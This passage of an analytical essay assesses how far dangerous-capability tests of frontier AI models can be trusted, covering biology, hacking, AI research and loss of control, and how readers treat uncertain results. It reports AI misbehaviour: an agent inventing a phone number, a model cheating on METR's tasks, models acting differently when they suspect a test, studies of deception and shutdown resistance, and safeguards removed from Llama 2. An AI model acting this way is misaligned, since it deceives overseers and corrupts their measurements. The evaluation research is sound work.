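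Even if everyone agreed on the labels, there would be too few models to estimate a test's accuracy precisely. If a test correctly classified ten dangerous models and ten harmless ones, it could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 26% of dangerous models and flag up to 26% of harmless ones. If both error rates were that high, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 2.9 and would raise a 10% probability of danger only to 24%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation assumes the twenty models are independent, and several would probably come from the same company and share training data.

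Testers could add many old, weak models to the harmless group, but those are easy to classify correctly. The test may still wrongly flag a current model that falls just short of dangerous, and developers most need accurate results for such models. Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. A test performs better in a study that compares very ill people with very healthy ones than it does on patients with ambiguous symptoms.

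### Evidence that could stand in for known cases

An uplift trial measures people's performance, so researchers don't need to label models. They randomly assign some participants to work with a model and others to work without it, then compare how many in each group complete a task. When the worry is misuse, this is the closest substitute for known cases because it directly measures how much the model helps people. But the task has to be a safe version of the harmful one, and a laboratory trial takes so long that newer models have usually replaced the tested ones by the time the results appear.

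Testers can also watch what a model does in the real world. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had put some login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The experiment cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and most of the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

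A single success like this shows that an agent can do the task, including the tedious parts that benchmarks leave out, but not how often it would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues warn that such trials cannot cleanly rank models. Human help can also make an agent look more independent than it is. Nobody can responsibly test an attack on a real hospital, so for dangerous capabilities the method works best on related skills such as setting up servers or opening accounts.

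OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how models behave in tests of whether they obey warnings with how they behave in ordinary use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. This surprised OpenAI, because one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use. The test was therefore an inaccurate measure of how often a model would disobey, but a useful guide to which models were better. The comparison covers conduct, not capability, but a dangerous-capability test could have the same pattern of errors. Its scores might then be evidence that this year's model is more capable than last year's, but not that it is below a fixed threshold of danger.

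Finally, testers can write down what a score predicts and check whether it comes true. This takes few resources and no dangerous experiments, but it requires developers to commit to a prediction, such as "novices using this model will complete the procedure twice as often", which they rarely do.

### Biology

Current models appear strong on tests of knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT, 2025) has 322 questions about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions that matched their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

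The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), mentioned earlier, had 153 participants and found much less evidence that models helped. Among the novices who could use mid-2025 models, 5.2% (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) of those who had only the internet.

With so few successes, chance could easily hide a large effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the models' effect ranges from cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have required about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the study had.

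The result is still some evidence against the models having doubled the completion rate. It is about 0.4 times as likely if they doubled the rate as if they made no difference. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of a doubling at about 28%. Other data from the trial suggest that the models did help. Hong and colleagues later pooled the individual tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have helped with single steps without getting more people through the whole sequence.

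The laboratory trial and the knowledge test measured different things, so the trial did not refute the test. The Virology Capabilities Test scores a model's answers to well-written questions. A novice in the laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice by hand. A model could have all the knowledge its score suggests and still give little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

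The trial could not have validated the knowledge test, because it used similarly capable models. Validation would take trials with several models whose scores differ widely, to see whether people do better with the higher-scoring ones. The trial is also weak evidence about 2026 models, which may be better at getting a novice to explain what went wrong. No randomised laboratory trial of those models appears to have been published.

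In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) illustrates how a test's format changes what it measures. Few people can name the capital of Laos from memory, but many can pick it from a list with London, Paris and Rome. She adds that a model's success at finding errors that testers inserted into published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. She considers this a normal limit of experiments, not a fault in the tests.

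Anthropic has tried to make its tests more like real work by having people use its models on demanding biology problems. The commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on one such exercise, which involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how novel its ideas were.

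The feasibility scores are more useful evidence than the time savings because graders were judging completed work. The time savings depend on people imagining how they would have done without the model, whereas Hong and colleagues had a comparison group that worked without one. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. The commentary agrees but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what feasibility score or time saving would have changed the decision.

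### Hacking

The missing ground truth matters less for cyber tests. When a model writes code meant to take control of a program, testers can run the code and see whether it works, without a theory of hacking skill or a panel of experts. If companies use the program, the test also closely resembles the real harm.

A high score on a cybersecurity test deserves more weight than one on a biology test, provided that testers rule out cheating and the task resembles a real attack. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes Claude models reaching real-world systems during safety tests in 2026. Such incidents imply that strong cyber scores reflect at least some ability that works outside the test.

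The harder problem is that models are saturating the tests. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cyber tests. By November, Mythos 5.2 had essentially saturated another, ExploitBench, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. On the larger ExploitGym, it solved 341 of 869 problems, or 39%. Some of those problems have no solution, and it is unclear how many, so the model may have less room to improve than the 39% suggests. If only 400 were solvable, it would already have solved 85% of them.

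The implications of saturation depend on the task. A near-perfect score means little if harmless models also solve the puzzles, as with the easy proxy described earlier. If the test uses real flaws in current software, near-perfect scores may mean that most new models are now dangerous. Such a test can no longer rank models, but a high score on it is still a reason for alarm.

Anthropic's next cyber threshold concerns a model that can run operations "completely and autonomously", develop novel means of attack and keep its hold on a network as defenders respond. High scores on separate problems don't establish that a model can do all this in sequence against active defenders. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5.2 cannot do this. The commentary's question, as with biology, is what result would have persuaded the company otherwise.

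Low scores are much less informative than high scores, because weak elicitation can produce them, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. Failure on a step that every attack needs would be more reassuring, but the most capable models now fail few of these steps.

### AI research

Companies also test whether their models could speed up AI research, because faster progress might leave too little time to develop safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests for this, so the scores no longer helped to rule out the next level of danger. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

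The survey of sixteen staff at one company was probably better evidence than a saturated test, because they had used the model on real research. But they share much of the same experience and a financial interest in the answer. The survey's detection rate is also unknown, because nobody has asked the same question about a model that later proved able to replace a researcher.

METR's work at Anthropic gives a reason to be cautious about relying on staff estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because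 one person's gains do not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

METR instead measured progress on an index that combines many benchmark scores, and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The choice of method mattered about as much as the sampling error. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. All these figures are above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but its size is much less certain. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress on research as a whole.

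The estimate is an imperfect check on earlier predictions because it also comes from benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so well-informed people underestimated the change. Anthropic's published estimates also rose, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, partly because the later figures included newer models. A reader in early 2026 who relied on expert opinion instead of saturated tests would probably have worried too little.

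#### A score close to the threshold

These estimates mattered because Anthropic's policy set a threshold for acceleration at about a doubling of the rate of progress. METR thought the mid-July models had plausibly crossed this early-warning threshold, but that view already drew on a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report and much unpublished data.

The system card for Mythos 5.2, released days after METR's review, put the acceleration at 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic fitted the trend 100 times, and 32 of the fits gave a factor of 2 or more. It still said it believed that using the model internally did not double the rate of progress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* objects that nobody could say this with confidence based on these figures.

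Anthropic's position has some merit, because the 1.88 covers acceleration from every cause, while the company's statement was about acceleration from using the model. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and applying that share to the 0.88 increase gives a factor of about 1.7. But METR considered the 80% very uncertain, and including that uncertainty would widen the interval, so the figures probably can't show which side of the threshold the model was on.

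The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced in an update to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects enough acceleration, and it now expected this from future models. The decision was therefore based on a forecast and didn't require the current model to meet the threshold in a test. This is sensible when a result is near a threshold, because waiting for a clear measurement would mean acting late.

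Later system cards have also tried to fill the gap with harder tests and outside opinions. Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of an internal set of research problems, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. It also came close to the maximum score on a long task where earlier models had reached between half and three-quarters of it. METR, which tested an early version, thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research, but said it was uncertain. Like METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, these results are much better at showing what a model can do than at setting an upper limit on its abilities.

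Outsiders can check little of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Loss of control

Tests of whether a model might escape human control are the hardest to interpret, because they concern what the model would do as well as what it can do. Uuk and colleagues looked at 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as deceiving people, copying itself to other computers and resisting shutdown. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to grade.

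Three of the authors rated each combination on construct validity, external validity and content validity (whether a test covers the whole property). They worked separately and settled differences by majority vote, though they may have seen the same AI-written notes on each study's weaknesses. They called a study's evidence speculative if they rated the study insufficient on any of the three. Otherwise, they called it strong if most of its ratings were "reasonable" and weak if most were "proceed with caution".

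| Judgement | What it means | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible | Strong evidence that models have the property | 0 |
| Weakly plausible | Weak evidence that they have it | 16 |
| Speculative | Insufficient validity of at least one kind | 4 |
| Weakly implausible | Weak evidence that they lack it | 4 |
| Highly implausible | Strong evidence that they lack it | 1 |

None of the 25 studies earned a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Most of the alarming studies used contrived situations, such as one where the model could achieve its goal only through harmful action. Uuk and colleagues also judged each property overall. They rated six weakly plausible, self-replication speculative, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) weakly implausible.

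These grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely", and nobody can convert it into a likelihood ratio. The review also leans towards striking demonstrations, because Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence and such demonstrations attract more attention than null results. The evidence still came out as weak despite this bias, which makes the overall judgement more credible. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that nobody could responsibly run a realistic test for the most dangerous properties, in which case a rule that applies only once tests have high external validity might never apply.

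The one strong result comes from Phuong and colleagues (2025), the study the review rated soundest, which found that models failed tests of situational awareness. It covered only models available by mid-2025. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal signals indicated that the model regarded the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This measure differs from the earlier tests, but a reader who relied on the 2025 finding would probably underestimate current models' situational awareness.

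cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the system card gives hardly any estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A reader who knew that it made the model behave better could mark a good result down. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use suggests that the effect sometimes runs the other way, so for now the reader doesn't even know the direction of the correction.

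### Reports that don't link scores to conclusions

Developers could reduce some of the uncertainty by explaining how they get from a score to a decision, but in 2025 the largest developers mostly did not. OpenAI reported that its model o3 had nearly saturated one of four biology tests and had matched or beaten human experts on the other three. It concluded that its models were only on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help, but did not say what further result would have led it to conclude that they could already do so. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, but published scores on just six multiple-choice tests and no human scores for comparison.

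Cyber reports had the same gap. OpenAI ruled out dangerous capabilities partly because its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking puzzles, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. Nobody outside the company could tell whether "enough" meant 75% or 95%. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described a biology benchmark as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic did not repeat this warning and said only that these models were below the threshold.

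Scores also depended heavily on the testers' effort. When Google DeepMind recalculated a model's score on a test of AI research skills to allow it several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. On some of METR's research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. But Sonnet 3.7 scored only 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so the tester appeared to matter far more than the new version of the model.

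The 2026 system cards are better on AI research. Anthropic's threshold was numerical, and the company published an estimate with an interval, so outsiders could see that its first conclusion was weakly supported. Outsiders still have no comparable number for biology or hacking.

Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) acknowledges the general problem that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The guidance covers a related kind of test, the safety evaluation, which it defines as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not of specific capabilities. A model that knows how to grow a virus but refuses to explain it might do well on such a test.

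Much of Anthropic's advice on safety tests would also improve capability tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company recommends checking automated graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that the order of answer options can change results. It wants testers to hold long conversations with a model, because people extract harmful information gradually and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard adds that automated graders may favour longer answers, or rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also gives harmful details.

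A developer that followed all this advice would get more accurate scores, but it would still have to show that those scores predict what an attacker could do.

### How far each kind of result should move a reader

A reasonable reader should give results very different weights depending on the domain.

| Domain | Raises concern | Lowers concern | Changes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Beating specialists at troubleshooting, modestly | A well-run laboratory trial with no effect, modestly and only for similar models and users | Participants' guesses about how they would have done without the model |
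| Hacking | Working attacks on realistic targets, strongly | Failure by well-equipped testers on a step every attacker needs | A low score after little effort; a high score on easy puzzles |
| AI research | Faster progress on broad measures, moderately | Outside experts' failure to find full automation, slightly | Staff polls; scores on saturated tests |
| Loss of control | Harmful behaviour in contrived scenarios, slightly | Good behaviour from a model that doesn't suspect a test, slightly | Good behaviour from a model that does |

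In biology, the knowledge tests justify believing that a lack of expert information is no longer much of an obstacle to someone with a capable model, but not that a novice could produce a pathogen. The trial by Hong and colleagues is some evidence against large effects from mid-2025 models, but little evidence about Mythos 5.2.

A model that repeatedly breaks into realistic systems in hacking tests has shown a dangerous ability, so these successes matter even if nobody knows the tests' exact false-positive rate. AI is quite likely speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but it is unclear whether it has doubled the pace, and current models probably can't do the research alone.

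The claim is much closer to the truth when the tests are used for reassurance. Current tests do not provide strong evidence in any of these domains that a leading model is incapable of causing severe harm, and whatever reassurance they do provide weakens with each new generation of models.

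## What readers do with results known to be weak

People who favor withholding weak results assume that readers will rely on them too heavily even when the limits are printed beside the score, while those who favor publishing them assume that a warning is enough. Both sides have mostly made these predictions without evidence.

The best evidence comes from outside AI. Psychologists have tested how people respond to numbers with a margin of error, and medical researchers have followed people who learned of an uncertain genetic risk. For AI, the closest substitute for such studies is what happened to a few weak results after they became public.

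### Experiments on numbers with a margin of error

A warning works only if readers notice it and then rely less on the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested something close to this. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how certain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and the people responsible for it.

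Three more experiments varied the topic, the wording and the width of the range. The table pools the results of all four experiments, which had 4,249 participants in total. It gives each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large.

| Change compared with seeing the estimate alone | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
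| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of a real article on unemployment. Those who saw the 3.9% rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% thought it was slightly less certain than those who saw no range, but trusted it just as much.

Van der Bles and colleagues take this as good news, because it suggests that statisticians can admit uncertainty without losing the public's trust. It is less encouraging for someone publishing a weak test result, who wants readers to rely on the number less. A range of 3.7% to 4.1% is so narrow that it gave readers little reason to trust the figure less. But another experiment used a much wider range, in an article saying that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Readers who saw this range trusted the number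 about as much as those who saw no range.

Halving or doubling the width of the range also did not significantly change people's ratings of how uncertain the number was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers lacked the context to tell a wide range from a narrow one. A minister who hears that a model's time horizon is between 5 and 40 hours may have the same difficulty.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found similar results in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.26. In a follow-up with 2,309 people in Britain, some participants read a forecast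 of 591 deaths a day. Those who also saw its range, 371 to 1,081, rated the forecast no more uncertain than those who didn't.

Kerr and colleagues advise communicators to give a range where they can and to avoid general statements that some uncertainty exists. This makes sense for someone who has a fairly good number and wants people to believe it. A general warning is more useful when a tester's number is bad, and it may be the only honest option if nobody knows the test's error rates.

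A warning that a result is weak can also lead readers to distrust the tester instead of the test. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. A tester that depends on its reputation therefore has some reason to keep its warnings mild.

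In an experiment on migration figures, people's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they responded to a warning about them. This suggests that readers of AI results, who also have strong opinions, might still respond to a warning. However, the participants had nothing to gain from either reading of the figures, whereas a company may lose a product launch if it takes a warning seriously.

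These experiments measured trust, which is an imperfect substitute for asking people to make a decision. Someone can fully trust the statement that unemployment fell by between 17,000 and 215,000 and still rightly base nothing on it. The experiments also concerned uncertainty about the number itself, which Kerr and colleagues distinguish from doubts about the quality of the evidence behind it. Van der Bles and colleagues left doubts about evidence quality for future research, but these are often the main problem with AI tests. For example, it may be unclear whether a hacking test measures hacking ability.

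### People who learned their risk of Alzheimer's disease

The debate over 23andMe's health reports was partly about what customers would do with uncertain results. Some of the best evidence comes from REVEAL, a series of American trials on the APOE gene. One variant of the gene, ε4, raises the risk of late-onset Alzheimer's disease without making it certain.

The first trial, whose main findings appeared in 2009, recruited close relatives of people with Alzheimer’s disease. According to the systematic review *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, everyone took the genetic test and received an estimate of their lifetime risk. A randomly chosen group learned which variants they had and received an estimate that included this result. The others received an estimate based only on family history, sex and age. The trial therefore compared people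 who knew only the base rate with people who also knew a test result, which is close to the choice between withholding an AI test result and publishing it.

According to *CONNECT4 APOE*, a later trial of ways to deliver APOE results, the REVEAL studies found that learning the result generally caused no clinically significant psychological harm, although ε4 carriers reported more distress about the test than non-carriers. This evidence is narrower than the number of publications suggests, because 11 of the 14 studies in the systematic review used REVEAL data and all 14 took place in the United States.

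People who bought a test directly also seem to have coped. *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk* reports that earlier research found no significant short-term depression or anxiety among ε4 carriers, whether they learned their result in a trial or from a consumer test. But measuring anxiety doesn't show whether anyone had unnecessary surgery or changed the dose of a medicine, as the FDA had feared.

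According to the same paper, people who learn their result may change their health habits even after hearing that no such change is proven to prevent the disease. That warning was about the remedy rather than the test, but it still shows people acting despite a stated limit. This mistake does little harm if they only exercise more, but it would do far more if it led a company to remove a safeguard.

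REVEAL participants also had much more help than most readers of an AI safety report. *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information* reports that staff taught them about the test's benefits, risks and limitations before each met a genetic counsellor in person. Later trials found some of this help unnecessary. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* reports that a shorter procedure, with a mailed brochure in place of one of the meetings, was no less safe. *CONNECT4 APOE* says that its trial had too few ε4 carriers to show whether giving them their results by telephone was also no less safe.

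A short, well-written explanation may therefore be enough when a knowledgeable person delivers the result. A board member may see only a score on a slide, with no explanation and no knowledgeable person to present it. Boards have some advantages over patients, because they can hire statisticians and agree in advance how they will use a result. But a patient who misreads a genetic test bears most of the consequences, whereas a badly safeguarded AI model may harm people who had no part in the decision. REVEAL gives good reason to doubt claims that people can't cope with uncertain results, but it is weak evidence that a company would discount a result that suited it.

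### Two biology studies from 2023 and 2024

In a policy debate, people can use weak results to support conclusions that the evidence doesn't justify. This happened with two early studies of AI and biological weapons, one of which supported an alarming conclusion and the other a reassuring one.

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (October 2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues examined the danger of making a model's weights public, which lets anyone alter the model. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 17 participants pretended to be terrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus and questioned two versions of Meta's model Llama 2. The standard version nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while the version that developers had altered to remove its safeguards nearly always tried to help.

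No participant found all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, although one came close. Gopal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were. They proposed laws to make developers liable for catastrophic misuse.

The study had no group that used only the internet. Participants could search the web during the exercise, and Gopal and colleagues acknowledged that published sources contained enough information to work out several routes to the virus. People with a search engine alone might have done just as well, so the study is almost no evidence that the altered model gave people more help than they already had. It does provide good evidence that safeguards are cheap to remove, since the alteration cost about $200.

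Within days, *Public Weights? (2023)*, by a SecureBio colleague of several of the researchers, praised parts of the paper but said it did not settle on one message. The critic could say so because the paper described the method in detail. But Gopal and colleagues did not mention the missing comparison in their abstract, and many people read only the abstract.

*Propaganda or Science*, a critical essay, checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models, and judged that none was good evidence for the ban. The best were statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest ultimately depended on a single experiment without a control group. The essay was hardly neutral, as its title suggests, and one policy paper may not be typical. Still, readers could not have told from the paper's long list of citations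 that most of them relied on one weak experiment.

In January 2024, the American research institute RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study with a comparison group. Twelve teams of three people had up to seven weeks to plan an attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Eight experts scored each plan for biological and operational feasibility, and the two ratings were combined into a viability score. Viability scores did not differ significantly between teams with a model and teams without one.

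Twelve plans are too few to provide much reassurance. If the plans were independent, a comparison of four with eight would detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention, only about 22% of the time. The effect would have to be about 1.9 standard deviations for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A finding of "no significant difference" is about 0.8 times as likely if the models have a large effect as if they have none. A reader who thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of a large effect only from 50% to 45%.

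Mouton and colleagues said in their key findings that future studies should have more researchers and test more models. They also said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. But the first item in the same list was the conclusion that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a still broader claim from RAND, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might be an overstatement because the study had tested only planning. RAND's newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) had introduced the study with the question of whether AI could help "launch" such an attack, which is much broader than whether it improves a written plan.

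Walsh pointed to another sign that the result was fragile. Partway through, RAND added a team with long experience of language models, because some of the original teams were struggling to get past the models' safety features. The new team scored almost twice as high as the comparable ones. This suggests that weak elicitation may have held back the original teams, but it doesn't prove that skilled prompting makes a model dangerous, because this was a single team whose members were also good at reading academic papers.

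Some coverage repeated a caveat, but not the most important one. DailyAI found it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan, and quoted Mouton's warning that future models might do better. That warning gives the impression that the study had settled the question for the models of 2023, which is doubtful because the study had so few teams.

Nearly two years later, two other RAND researchers came to a very different conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons, and warned that flawed safety assessments could create a false sense of security. They reported conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions for a hazardous virology procedure. Conversations can show that a model gives correct steps, but not that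 a user would succeed with its help or fail without it. Hong and colleagues later ran a trial to test whether a model's help made that difference.

In both the 2023 and the 2024 study, the people who produced the result overstated it before any journalist or politician had read it. Withholding a result from the public would leave that kind of error in place, whereas publication at least allowed Walsh and others to object. It is unclear whether those objections reached the officials then deciding how to regulate AI.

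### METR's headline numbers

METR has published the limits of its time horizon estimates from the start. In January 2026, a main author of its original paper wrote that many people had still overstated the estimates' precision and drawn conclusions that the evidence did not fully support.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long a person would need to do them, but readers often treat it as the length of time an AI system can work alone. Another common mistake is to assume that people can safely delegate any task shorter than the horizon, even though some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Readers also apply the figure to unrelated work, although horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

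METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether one model was 10% or 20% ahead of another. The paper's main purpose was to estimate how fast horizons were growing over several years, and errors in the figure for any one model hardly affect that trend.

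This is the most direct evidence that an interested and fairly expert audience can misread results even when their limits are stated. It is still one researcher's impression. The author did not count how many people made each mistake, and readers who understood the figures would have been less noticeable. The list suggests that giving each new model an exact-looking number encourages people to rank models, which is one of the uses the data support least.

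METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR warned that none of them was robust, and three technology outlets repeated the warning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the test to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the figures barely usable. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gave all three estimates and explained that they did not show the model could reliably do 270 hours of human work.

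Even so, two of the three outlets used the numbers to compare models, though their writers understood and passed on the warning that should have ruled this out. The Decoder put "Mythos still leads" in a subheading, although Claude Mythos Preview's estimate of at least 16 hours is higher than only the lowest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer said the 11.3-hour figure put the new model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, before explaining why METR didn't trust that figure.

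Three outlets that specialise in technology can't represent the whole press, let alone social media or briefings inside companies. Journalists were also unusually likely to report the warning, because the cheating that made the result unreliable was the most interesting part of the story. A journalist has much less reason to mention that a biology test used too few questions, or that its human graders often disagreed.

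### Testing the readers who make decisions

The readers who matter most are the executives, officials and safety staff who decide whether a model needs safeguards. The experiments and trials described above did not study them, and the AI cases show what people wrote but seldom what they decided. An institution can also fail to repeat its own warnings about a test's limits, as when Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models left out the company's earlier warning about a saturated biology benchmark.

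A fairly simple experiment could test directly how weak results affect decisions. Researchers would give all decision-makers the same description of a model and its base rate of danger, then randomly assign each person to see no test result, a reassuring score from a weak test, or the same score with the test's limits stated. Everyone would then decide whether to keep the safeguards on. If the people who saw the limits decided much like those who saw no result, stating the limits would be enough, but if they decided like those who saw only the score, the case for withholding would be much stronger.

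With about 170 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 50% of one group and 35% of another removed safeguards. The hard part would be recruiting about 500 people who make such decisions, but students of public policy or business could take part in a first version.

Hypothetical choices may also differ from real ones. *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk* reports a survey in which people who imagined receiving a genetic result expected to feel worried and sad, even when the imagined risk was low, but studies of people who received real results found little lasting distress. Government institutes that already brief officials could run a cheaper check on real decisions by asking them a week later what a result had shown and left open.

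## Conditions under which restriction is justified

Nobody has measured how often executives and officials misread results from low-validity tests. We can still work out how much damage a misreading would do, and how common misreadings would have to be for withholding a result to do more good than harm.

### The cost of following a weak test

This example uses the weak test from the earlier examples, which flags 60% of dangerous models and clears 50% of harmless ones, and again assumes that 10% of models are dangerous. An outside institute runs the test, and developers learn the result only if the institute releases it. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100 units, mostly through harm to other people. Safeguards prevent the harm completely but cause a loss of 15 units.

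Without the test, the policy with the lowest average loss is to release every model unprotected. One model in ten then causes 100 units of harm, an average loss of 10 units per model, whereas protecting every model would mean a loss of 15 units per model.

Suppose developers instead treat the result as pass or fail and add safeguards to every flagged model. For 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous:

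- safeguards on 60 dangerous and 450 harmless models cost 510 × 15 = 7,650 units;
- the 40 dangerous models that pass cause 40 × 100 = 4,000 units of harm;
- the total is 11,650 units, or 11.65 per model.

Following the test therefore costs 1.65 units more per model than ignoring it. The 60 correct alarms save 85 units each, or 5,100 in total, but the 450 false alarms waste 6,750. A developer who reasoned correctly would avoid this loss by not adding safeguards after a positive result, because at this cost they are worth adding only if the probability of danger exceeds 15%, and a positive result raises it to only 11.8%.

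If safeguards instead cost 11 units, ignoring the test still costs 10 per model. Following it costs 5,610 units for safeguards and 4,000 for missed dangers, or 9.61 per model, so the same test now saves 0.39 per model. The break-even probability falls to 11%, and the probability that a model is dangerous after a positive result is just above that.

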